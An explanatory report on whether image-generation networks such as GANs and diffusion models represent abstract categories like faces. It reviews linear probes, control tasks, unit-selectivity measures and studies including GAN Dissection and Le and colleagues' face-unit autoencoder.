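# Whether image-generation networks represent abstract categories such as faces

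## How image generators work and what the question asks

An image generator is a neural network trained to produce images. Depending on its design, it starts from a list of random numbers, a field of visual noise or a text prompt. For some years, the better generators have produced human faces that pass for photographs. Engineers supply a large collection of images and a rule for scoring the network's output, but they don't program in a description of a face. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until the output scores well.

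A category, such as faces or trees, is a class of things whose members can look different. For example, one face might be old and seen in profile, and another young, seen from the front and half in shadow. A generator that can draw both might contain a representation of what they have in common, or it might draw them without one.

### Layers, units and activations

A neural network performs simple calculations in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored values called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a small extra step such as setting negative totals to zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training changes the weights, but afterwards they stay fixed, and only the numbers passing through the network differ from one image to the next. The layers between the input and the finished picture are called hidden layers.

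In many image generators, the numbers in a hidden layer form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel covers the whole picture area, usually more coarsely than the final image does. A unit is one channel, or one neuron in a layer without channels. Its activation is its value for one image, or at one place in that image, and "activation" can also mean a layer's whole list of values. The often-cited *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined generators with 512 units in a middle layer. The network therefore holds 512 numbers at every point on that layer's grid, and any trace of a face at that stage must be somewhere in those numbers.

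### Three kinds of generator

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt image, which pushes the networks towards codes that lose as little information as possible. The decoder alone can generate images if it is given a suitable code, but a code picked at random usually produces an unrecognisable image. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in the early 2010s, addresses this problem by training the encoder to spread its codes over a known bell-shaped distribution, from which a user can then draw new ones. Autoencoders used alone tend to produce blurry pictures, and they are now mostly used as components of larger systems. Stable Diffusion,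 a family of text-to-image models, uses one to compress images before another network works on them.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates which are real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two apart and improving the generator's ability to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator learns only from a signal, passed back through the discriminator, about which changes to its pixels would have made the image more convincing. It never receives a photograph as input. Once training ends, the discriminator is no longer needed. Bau and colleagues studied the generator because it must hold everything needed to produce the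 full range of images, while a discriminator needs only whatever separates real images from generated ones.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a clean image, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate the clean image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little noise at each time step until an image remains. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses 50 steps, numbering time from 1 (noise) down to 0 (finished image). The denoiser produces new activations at each step, so a claim about what it represents has to specify the time step. Text-to-image models add a text encoder, a separate language network that turns the prompt into numbers the denoiser receives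 at every step. Many systems run the denoiser both with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

The text encoder complicates any question about categories. If a user types "a face", the encoder has already learned from language to distinguish faces from other categories, and the denoiser might only need to produce an image that matches the encoder's output. An unconditional model trains on images alone, without labels or captions, so it must have learned whatever it represents about faces from pictures. Evidence about one kind of model therefore can't substitute for evidence about the other. Text encoders have also become more capable. The FLUX.2 generators, for example, use Mistral Small, a general-purpose language model, according to a course guide from the University of Virginia.

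### The puzzle

*GAN Dissection* contains the best-known version of the puzzle. A well-trained GAN seems to have learned facts about objects, such as that a door can appear on a building but not on a tree. Bau and colleagues asked whether objects emerge "as pure pixel patterns without any explicit representation of objects", or whether the network contains internal variables that correspond to the objects people perceive. They also asked whether any such variables cause the objects to appear in the image or are merely active when the objects appear.

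The question is difficult partly because "represent" has several meanings. Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for a layer's activations, whatever they are. In that sense, every generator has a representation of every image it draws, but it doesn't follow that the generator represents categories. Someone who says that a network "represents faces" usually means something more, and can mean any of six things.

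1. The information is present. Evidence for this would be a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from a layer's activations, that could tell whether an image will contain a face, including for images outside its training set.
2. Some component responds to faces. Here one would look for a unit, or a direction (a fixed combination of many units), that is reliably more active for faces than for other things.
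3. That component causes faces to be drawn. An intervention, meaning a change made to the activations by hand, should remove faces when it turns the component off and add them when it turns the component on, with the rest of the picture largely intact.
4. The component is abstract. It should respond in the same way, and have the same effect, for faces that share little at the level of pixels, such as a lit frontal portrait and a pencil profile.
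5. It is one thing. A single component should account for all these cases, with no need for a collection of separate ones for eyes, beards, profiles and so on.
6. It is the category people have. Its responses and effects should follow human judgements in the awkward cases too, such as masks, cartoon animals and electrical sockets that look surprised.

The claim about information is much weaker than it sounds. Write z for the random numbers that enter a GAN's generator, r for the activations of one hidden layer and x for the finished image. The early layers compute r = h(z) and the later ones compute x = f(r). Since the later layers compute the image from r alone, r must contain enough information to determine whether any visible object is in the image. Bau and colleagues therefore took the presence of this information as given and asked how the network encodes it. The same argument applies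 to z, which is only a list of random numbers, and to the pixels of the finished image. A probe's success is therefore interesting only to the extent that the probe is simple and could have failed.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again. Skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so no single layer near it has to hold all the information. Tinaz and colleagues suspected that these connections also weakened their interventions, because information could still reach the output by another route. A failed intervention in such a network is therefore weak evidence that the component it targeted has no causal role.

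A unit can be active wherever there is a face without helping to draw the face. For example, it might draw the collars under faces, so turning it off would ruin the collars and leave the faces alone. A unit can also affect faces without being specific to them. Turning off a unit that sharpens every edge in the picture might ruin the faces along with everything else. *GAN Dissection* has a stricter condition that deals with both cases. It counts the activations at a given place as explicitly representing a category if the units can be split into two groups, such that drawing the object there depends mainly on one group and is insensitive to the other.

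A component that passed this test might still produce the same frontal, evenly lit face every time it was turned on. It would be a single component that causes faces, but it would capture nothing that a profile and a frontal view have in common. A network might instead have separate components for noses, eyes and mouths, each of which worked across every angle and style, but nothing that represented the whole face. Abstraction and unity are therefore independent, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

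A unit can represent an abstract category that differs from the human one. Bau and colleagues were particularly interested in units that matched objects of very varied appearance, and wrote that such units would suggest that GANs generate objects "using similar abstractions as humans". One of their examples was a unit that matched dining tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different viewpoints. This is good evidence that the unit responds to tables, and some evidence that it represents them abstractly. It does not show whether the unit's boundary falls where a person would put it, because two categories can include all the same ordinary tables and still differ on a desk or a packing crate.

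### Which generators researchers have been able to open

All but the simplest tests of these claims require reading or changing a network's activations, which is possible only with access to its weights. Most published work therefore covers a few downloadable models. The GANs are Progressive GAN and its successor StyleGAN, both from Nvidia. The diffusion models are mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, often in its "Turbo" version, which can make an image in a single step. Newer work still uses similar models. For example, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, a denoiser built on the transformer design also used in language models.

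The GANs have their own limitation for studying faces. *GAN Dissection* covered generators of scenes such as kitchens, churches and conference rooms, in which people are at most one item among many. The best-known StyleGAN models, by contrast, were trained only on portraits. Such a network never has to distinguish faces from anything else, so it may not need a component that marks the category, and a researcher could hardly detect one if it were always on. The network can still show what varies between faces, such as age or pose.

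The studied models are also much weaker than the current best. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which rates generators by asking people to choose between pairs of images, covered releases up to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first with a rating of 1195. The best model with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 18th with 1035. SDXL was 161st with 677. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the model that Tinaz and colleagues studied, was last of 165 with 455. If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader's image to that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 98% of the time.

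Other rankings are much the same. Arena (2026), another site based on user votes, had two OpenAI models, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, at the top of its table for art prompts on 29 November 2026, and Qwen-Image-2.1 was again the best open model. Proprietary models filled the first twelve places in Arena's 9 April table for portraits, which are closer to the subject of this report.

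Outsiders know very little about how the leading image generators work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the sources of the training data and describes the safety filters at length, but it does not give the network's architecture or even say whether it is a diffusion model. Yet people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

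Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion weights, can both be downloaded, so researchers could in principle examine either. But a study has to run a model many thousands of times, and FLUX.2 [dev] needs about 64 gigabytes of memory with its weights stored as 16-bit numbers, according to the University of Virginia guide. Older models take less computing power to run, and results on them are easier to compare with earlier results.

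It is uncertain how far findings about old models apply to new ones. Tinaz and colleagues expected similar internal concepts to appear in other diffusion models, including those with transformer denoisers, because they thought the task of removing noise shapes what a network learns more than its exact design does. This conjecture is reasonable but they did not test it, and some newer systems have changed more than the denoiser. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), described HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 as a single transformer that handles text and pixels together, replacing the usual text encoder, autoencoder and diffusion model. In such a network, there may be no clear answer to whether a category belongs to the language side or the image side. The argument from a shared training task applies to OpenAI's models only if they too learn by removing noise, which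 nobody outside the company can check.

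## Reading a category out of the hidden layers

A GAN's hidden layer must contain whatever the finished image will show, so Bau and colleagues asked how the layer encodes it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes a similar point about language models that applies to any network. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict any property of that input.

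A probe's accuracy on a hidden layer depends partly on how easy the layer makes the category to read and partly on the probe's own computation, and an experimenter has to separate the two. Face-detection software, for example, can find faces in an image's pixels, but this doesn't mean that the pixels represent faces explicitly, because the software does the computation needed to find them.

### How a linear probe works

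The usual way to limit what a probe can work out for itself is to make it linear. For a layer with n units, whose activations are r₁ to rₙ, a linear probe computes the score

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

and, for a yes-or-no property, converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels on a set of example images. It leaves the generator unchanged. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on other images.

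Suppose a layer has three units, and a trained face probe has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. An image with activations 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets a score of 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.3, which gives a 79% probability of a face. An image with activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 gets a score of 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.2, which gives a 23% probability. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along it an image's activations lie.

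A linear probe can miss information that a layer contains. Imagine a layer with two units, each either on (1) or off (0), where a face is present when exactly one unit is on and absent otherwise. No choice of weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b lets a linear probe separate the two cases. Its score would have to be positive when only the first unit is on (w₁ + b > 0) and when only the second is on (w₂ + b > 0), so w₁ + w₂ + 2b would have to be positive. The score would also have to be negative when both are off (b < 0) and when both are on (w₁ + w₂ + b < 0), which makes the same sum negative. A probe with its own hidden layer could solve this easily.

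A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, so its successes are informative. Linear readability also matters because each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network could pick out a linearly readable category in one step. However, *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a study of diffusion models that plan routes for cars, repeats in its background discussion the standard caution that successful decoding does not establish that a model uses the decoded information.

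A linear probe on a large layer can fit even random labels if the training set is small enough. Several layers of Stable Diffusion have 1,280 units, and a probe on one of them can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,281 images, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. With a training set of that size, only the probe's accuracy on new images can show whether the layer carries information about the category.

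### Controls

Several controls help to separate the layer's contribution from the probe's. An experimenter can shuffle the labels among the images, retrain the probe and check that its accuracy on new images falls to chance. If it doesn't, the training and test sets probably share something they shouldn't. The experimenter can also probe a copy of the network with random weights, since even random layers pass on a good deal of information about their input. A third control is to run the same probe on the raw pixels, or on whatever else the network receives. If the probe does equally well on that input, the network hasn't made the property any easier to read.

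Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used controls of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained one linear probe to mark which pixels of a generated image would belong to the main foreground object, and another to estimate the depth of the scene at each pixel. Generated images have no labels, so they used two existing vision networks to label them. After removing unsuitable images, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing. They scored the foreground probe by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. The probe averaged 0.85 out of a possible 1 at the last of 15 denoising steps. The best probe on a copy of the denoiser with random weights reached 0.30. The depth probe's average error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the random copy.

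Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on a compressed image, so Chen and colleagues also probed a layer of the autoencoder that handles this compressed image. At the fifth step, the foreground probe scored 0.84 on the denoiser and only 0.15 on the autoencoder. At the last step, the scores were 0.85 and 0.71. This suggests that the denoiser's own computation had made the foreground information readable by the fifth step, when it was still hard to read from the compressed image. By the last step, much of it was also easy to read from the nearly finished picture.

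Hewitt and Liang devised a control for the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second was so good at memorising that its success was weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the same measure.

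*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, that random tags can't be encoded in the activations. If a layer records which word it is processing, a probe can easily look up the word's tag, so its accuracy isn't entirely due to the probe's own learning. The paper introduced a new kind of probe that learned a control task with random tags to 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the labels can be described using the activations, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy.

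Control tasks are also harder to build for images. Words recur, so a probe can reuse in testing a tag it memorised in training, but photographs don't normally recur. A visual version could assign random labels to whole kinds of thing, putting spaniels, teapots and buses in one group and terriers, kettles and trams in another. If a probe learned "face" much more easily than such arbitrary groups, that would be good evidence that the layer already partly separated faces from other things.

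Even accuracy on new images can mislead if those images resemble the training images too closely. In *Exploring real–synthetic boundaries in diffusion latent space*, Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini (2026) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes real and AI-generated objects differently. They took pictures of seven kinds of object, including people, cats and cars, and averaged the denoiser's activations over the area of each object, calling the result its prototype. A linear probe told real from synthetic prototypes with 99.26% accuracy. But when they trained it on synthetic objects from one image generator and tested it on those from another, accuracy fell to between 53% and 66%, because the probe had mostly learned features specific to particular generators.

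A simpler method, which compares each object with its nearest neighbours in the training set, did better on unfamiliar generators, scoring 77% to 88%. Bonechi and colleagues therefore concluded that some of the signal transfers, but that they hadn't established a general boundary between real and synthetic images. The signal also wasn't unique to an image generator, since four networks built for other purposes scored 93% to 98% on whole images, compared with 99% for Stable Diffusion. A probe for faces could also fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. If it were trained and tested only on well-lit portraits, it might have learned to detect skin tones and blurred backgrounds, and an experimenter would need to test it on profiles, drawings and statues to find out.

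### A thousand nouns in Stable Diffusion

In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) used probes to find out where a text-to-image model's categories come from. They used 1,000 concrete nouns that crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as "is it dangerous?" Each rating was the median from at least three people. They gave the model each noun as a one-word prompt and generated 50 images from different random noise. They recorded activations throughout the text encoder, CLIP, which was trained separately to match captions with pictures. They also recorded activations at each of the denoiser's 50 steps, both at the bottleneck and at the output, which is the compressed image passed to the next step.

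They trained a separate linear probe for every attribute at every location. Each probe trained on 800 nouns and then predicted the ratings of the other 200, and they repeated this five times so that every noun served once as a test. The training method, ridge regression, minimises

α(β₁² + β₂² + …) + the sum of the squared prediction errors,

where the βs are the probe's weights. The first term discourages large weights, and the experimenter sets its strength, α. To check that the predictions were better than chance, Braunstein and colleagues shuffled the human ratings 2,500 times and counted how often the predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones.

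At the denoiser's final output, 99.74% of the probes passed this test at the 5% level, or all but three of the 1,145 probes across 229 attributes and five test groups. This shows that the compressed image retains information about almost every attribute, but a probe can pass while predicting only slightly better than chance. Because the shuffling took place after training, the test shows only whether the predictions relate to the ratings at all. Unlike a control task, it doesn't separate the layer's contribution from the probe's.

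On average, the errors were smallest at the last layer of the text encoder. They were nearly constant across the 50 steps at the denoiser's bottleneck. They were always larger at the output, where they rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that Stable Diffusion's human-like representation of objects comes from CLIP, and that the denoiser acts as a "visual decoder" for it.

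The probe for "Is it a person?", the attribute closest to faces, failed the significance test at the text encoder's output in at least one of the five groups. This doesn't mean that CLIP can't distinguish people from other things. One rating was far more common than the others for this attribute, presumably because few of the nouns name people. A probe can then get a small error by setting its weights close to zero and always predicting the most common rating, and a few exceptions can make its result non-significant. Braunstein and colleagues gave this explanation for this attribute and for "does it have feathers?" and "is it a specific gender?".

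The same problem affects some of their other comparisons. They found smaller errors for attributes of living things, such as "does it have some sort of nose?", than for attributes of physical appearance. But they measured error in rating points. If nearly every noun has the same rating for an attribute, the error will be small however little the probe has learned. Comparing the same attributes at different locations avoids this problem, so the finding about the text encoder is more reliable.

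Braunstein and colleagues also examined how attributes relate to one another. They called two attributes entangled for people if human ratings of them were significantly similar or opposed, and entangled in the model if the same was true of the two probes' weights. The table gives the percentage of attribute pairs in each group.

| Location of the probes | Entangled only in the model | Entangled only for people | Model and people agree |
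|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| Denoiser bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| Denoiser output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

The researchers took the first two columns of figures as further evidence for their conclusion that the text encoder keeps attributes separate and that these mix as the image forms. But in the last column, agreement with people is lowest at the text encoder and highest at the denoiser's output, which counts against the claim that the text encoder's representation is the most human-like.

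Part of the pattern might also come from the test. Before training the probes, Braunstein and colleagues compressed the activations to about 120 numbers for the text encoder and 1,550 to 1,950 for the denoiser's output. Two unrelated lists of n weights have a similarity of roughly 1/√n by chance, which is about 0.09 for 120 weights and 0.02 for 1,700. A similarity of 0.06 would therefore count as entanglement only at the output.

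### Whether the denoiser is only a visual decoder

The experiment was bound to favour the text encoder. The ratings describe nouns, and a noun reaches the denoiser only through the text encoder's output. The starting noise contains no information about it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers this situation. If N is the noun, C the text encoder's output and D the denoiser's activations, then

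I(N; D) ≤ I(N; C),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The denoiser could not have held more information about the noun than the text encoder gave it. It could have made that information easier for a linear probe to read, but its training doesn't reward it for keeping "is it dangerous?" readable in a nearly finished image.

Predicting the ratings was also harder from the denoiser's activations than from CLIP's output. CLIP's output for "bear" is always the same list of numbers, but the denoiser's activations vary because the 50 images of bears can differ in pose, distance and background. The rating to be predicted is the same for all 50 because it is for the word "bear", and it would not change if a picture of the bear came out badly. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledged that they would need labelled images to study what the generated pictures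 show, and said they planned to collect them.

A better readout from the text encoder doesn't show that the denoiser represents nothing. The 99.74% figure comes from the denoiser's output. The bottleneck is harder to interpret because text features enter the denoiser before that point, and Braunstein and colleagues suspected that this explained its low errors. They also skipped the layers between the bottleneck and the output, where others have found the clearest categories. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) compared denoiser activations with people's choices of the odd one out among three things, and found the best match in intermediate layers, not the bottleneck.

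Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the decoder claim. A prompt such as "car in the street" doesn't specify where the car will be or how far away, so the denoiser has to determine both. By the second step, when the image still looked like noise, a linear probe could read the car's outline from the denoiser's activations. When Chen and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe placed the object elsewhere, the object in the finished image tended to move as well. The denoiser therefore represents at least some facts about a scene that it can't have received from the text encoder. These facts concern layout, though, so the text encoder could still supply the categories.

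Some evidence supports that weaker claim. Linhardt and colleagues found that adding a text prompt greatly improved the match with human choices when the image was very noisy. At that stage the picture contains little to recognise, and the prompt may be the only good source of the category.

Researchers can remove the prompt's influence by giving the model a real photograph, with some noise added, and an empty prompt. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For cat and dog photographs, activations from a layer part-way between the bottleneck and the output were best for identifying breeds, while the bottleneck mostly captured where the animal was in the frame. For more varied objects, such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck did separate the categories, perhaps because their outlines differ so much. The classifier had four convolutional layers,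 so it was much more powerful than a linear probe, but it received no help from a prompt.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It probes generators that normally receive a category label, but replaces the label with a blank so that it can't leak into the activations. The generators were still trained with labels, however, which may have taught them which differences between images matter. The same reservation applies to *Gen4U* (2026), which studied large video generators trained extensively on captioned video. It found that they develop features useful for many recognition tasks. Their internal states matched a text encoder's most closely when the video was about 60% noise, although they hadn't been trained to match it.

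### Generators trained without text

Only models trained without text or labels can show what a network can learn from images alone. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, studied several of these, including one trained on portraits. They added noise to a real portrait, ran the denoiser on it and enlarged the activations to the size of the image, so every pixel had its own list of 8,448 numbers. A group of ten small networks then used these lists to assign each pixel to one of 34 classes, such as eyelashes, nostril or upper lip.

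Twenty labelled portraits were enough to train the probes. On 20 others, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 59.1%, calculated for each class as the area the two regions share divided by the area that either covers. Activations from the middle layers of the denoiser's second half worked best, and later denoising steps worked better than early ones. Baranchuk and colleagues also grouped pixels by their activations, without using labels, and the groups often coincided with recognisable parts of the face. This is useful evidence because a trained probe can't have produced those groups.

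But other networks trained on the same portraits came close. One that learned to fill in missing patches of images scored 58.8%, and an autoencoder scored 57.3%. Readable face parts therefore don't seem to be unique to diffusion models. Baranchuk and colleagues also used non-linear probes and didn't report results for an untrained denoiser or for raw pixels. For GANs, however, *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) found that a linear transformation of the activations was enough to divide the generated images into labelled regions.

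The training data is the larger limitation for the category "face". Like the StyleGAN models trained only on portraits, this denoiser had to learn how noses differ from cheeks but never had to distinguish a face from anything else.

A model trained on varied photographs is a better test. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a small denoiser on about 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of animals, objects and scenes, without using its labels. They reduced each image to 512 numbers by averaging each of the 512 channels at the bottleneck over the picture area. They then generated new images constrained to have the same 512 numbers as a chosen photograph. The new images resembled the photograph in overall layout and many details, so the numbers capture a good deal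 of what an image looks like.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm instead of a probe. It grouped images with similar hidden-layer values, and the researchers then looked at what the images in each group had in common. The groups were well separated but only partly matched human-assigned categories. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced. One group contained both athletes and dogs on grass. When the researchers started the algorithm from the human categories, it moved away from them and produced groups similar to the earlier ones. They concluded that object identity is not the kind of pattern that helps most in removing noise.

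This is the best evidence here that an image generator doesn't organise pictures by category on its own. The categories may still be readable, because clustering picks up the largest differences between images, while a linear probe can find a direction that accounts for very little of the overall variation. Kadkhodaie and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had used activations from such models to classify images with considerable success. Those results provide little evidence about faces in particular, since "face" is not among ImageNet's standard thousand labels. But one of the 512 channels responded most strongly to dog faces and another to pictures of people, even though the images as a whole did not cluster that way.

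## Units that respond to faces

The channel that responded most strongly to pictures of people suggests measuring single units, which is a more direct test than a probe. The experimenter trains a probe's weights, but the network itself computes a unit's response. A unit that reliably separated faces from everything else would therefore be better evidence than a successful probe. But a unit whose strongest responses are to faces can still fail to respond to most faces, or respond almost as strongly to clocks and plates.

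### Measuring selectivity

A unit's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one category than to others. To measure it in a recognition network, which sorts images into categories, an experimenter feeds in labelled images and records the unit's activation for each. In a generator, the experimenter records the unit's activation while the network produces an image, then labels the image. Many measures also need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing.

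Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show faces, and a unit fires on 90% of the faces and 5% of the other images. It fires 90 times for faces and 495 times for other things, so it is right only about 15% of the time. This proportion is the unit's precision. Let h be the hit rate (the share of faces on which the unit fires), f the false-alarm rate (the share of other images on which it fires) and p the share of images that show faces. Then

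precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

If half the images showed faces, the same unit would have a precision of 95%.

Other measures rate this unit very differently. Informedness, which is h − f when worked out at a given threshold, is 0.85 out of a possible 1. A third measure compares the mean activation for faces, μ₁, with the mean for all other images, μ₂:

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

If the unit's activation is always either 0 or 1, this comes to 0.89. Neither measure depends on how common faces are. The unit's accuracy, the share of all images it classifies correctly, is 95%, which is lower than the 99% that always answering "no face" would score.

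### A face unit in an autoencoder

The best-known search for a face unit used a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained an autoencoder on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had nine layers and about a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Faces were fairly common in the frames but far from dominant. Standard face-detection software found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches.

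The researchers then tested every unit on 37,000 new images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, and the rest were other objects from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The best unit reached 81.7% accuracy, well above the alternatives they tried.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
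| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in a standard six-layer autoencoder | 70.9% |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71.0% |
| Best unit in a standard three-layer autoencoder | 72.3% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The linear filters were patches taken from the training images. To use one as a detector, the researchers measured how closely each test image matched it.

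Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the measured accuracy, but with 37,000 images it can't inflate it by much. The random network's best unit was chosen the same way, and it barely beat giving the same answer for every image. The most informative comparison is with the network trained after face-detection software had removed the frames containing faces. Its best unit did worse than the best linear filter, so the 81.7% accuracy depended on the network having seen faces, though nobody had labelled them.

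The unit is still a mediocre detector. It made about 6,800 mistakes on the test set, roughly half as many as giving the same answer for every image would. Le and colleagues didn't report how many of these were missed faces and how many were false alarms. If the unit had the same error rate on faces as on other images, then in a collection where 1% of images showed faces, only about 4% of the images it fired on would show one.

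The researchers also tested whether the unit still responded when a face's appearance changed. They moved and resized ten face images, used ten sequences of a turning head, and plotted the unit's average response. The response remained strong under all three changes. This makes it unlikely that the unit was matching a fixed template of pixels, but ten faces are a small sample, and the test didn't include drawings or other images that differ as much from photographs.

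Finally, they looked for the unit's preferred stimulus. They picked out the 48 test images that activated it most, and they computed an ideal image by adjusting pixels to maximize its activation while holding the image's overall magnitude fixed. The computed image looked like a face, and they concluded that the unit had learned the concept of faces. However, a preferred stimulus only shows what activates a unit most, not how the unit responds to the thousands of ordinary faces and objects that activate it less.

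The experiment bears on image generators because of how the network learned. A recognition network receives a label with every training image, so its training directly rewards separating the labelled categories. The autoencoder, like an unconditional generator, had only the images. Each of its three stages learned by minimising

reconstruction error + 0.1 × a penalty on the activity of groups of units.

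The first term is standard for an autoencoder. The second encourages the stage to group similar features, which makes its responses more tolerant of small changes in the image. Neither term is specific to faces, so a face-selective unit can emerge from training that rewards only a compact description of images.

But rebuilding the input may not be enough on its own. The standard autoencoders did no better than the network that had seen no faces, so the grouping of features, or some other part of the design, must have contributed a good deal. The face unit is also in the encoder, not the decoder, and the researchers didn't test whether increasing its activation would produce an image of a face.

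### Object detectors in recognition networks

Networks trained with labels seem most likely to contain units that detect a category. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for such units in AlexNet, an influential 2012 network that sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers for the 721,536 images it classified correctly, and measured each unit's selectivity in several ways.

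Since ImageNet has no category for faces, the study's clearest examples were units that responded to monarch butterflies. For one of these units, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Earlier researchers had called any unit above 0.75 on this measure an object detector. The monarch unit scored 0.92 on the comparison of mean activations and 0.82 on informedness at its best threshold. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch images didn't activate it at all.

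Gale and colleagues also used a much stricter measure. They ranked all the images by how strongly they activated a unit, and measured what share of a category's images came before the first image of anything else. For the best unit in the network, this was 8% of the monarch images. One odd or mislabelled picture could ruin a good unit's score, but the results were similar when the researchers allowed 5% of the top-ranked images to come from other categories.

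Their other main argument is weaker. At the threshold that gave the highest informedness, at least 96% of the images that made each tested unit fire came from outside its category. But monarchs were only 0.17% of the images, so even if a unit fired on every monarch and just 1% of the other images, about 85% of the images it fired on would not be monarchs. The unit with the highest informedness scored 0.91, so it separated monarchs from other images very well, even though it couldn't have picked them out by itself.

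Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet had no object detectors in its hidden layers, but they accepted that the standard for calling a unit an object detector is partly a matter of choice. One standard they considered reasonable requires a unit, at some threshold, to fire on most members of the category and to fire more often for members than for other things. They thought that a typical "monarch unit" responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere. On this view, the unit provides evidence that an image shows a monarch, which later layers combine with evidence from other units.

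They also tested how reliable preferred stimuli are. Using a separate image generator, they made 100 images that strongly activated each unit, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. For 59% of the units in the output layer, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, but this was true of only 3% to 4% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. Even when volunteers agreed, the object they saw often did not match the category that activated the unit most. For one unit, all the volunteers reported objects, and the common answer was dogs. The photograph that activated this unit most showed a retriever, but the category with the highest mean activation was computer monitors. The face-like image from Le and colleagues' autoencoder is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although Le and colleagues also measured that unit's accuracy.

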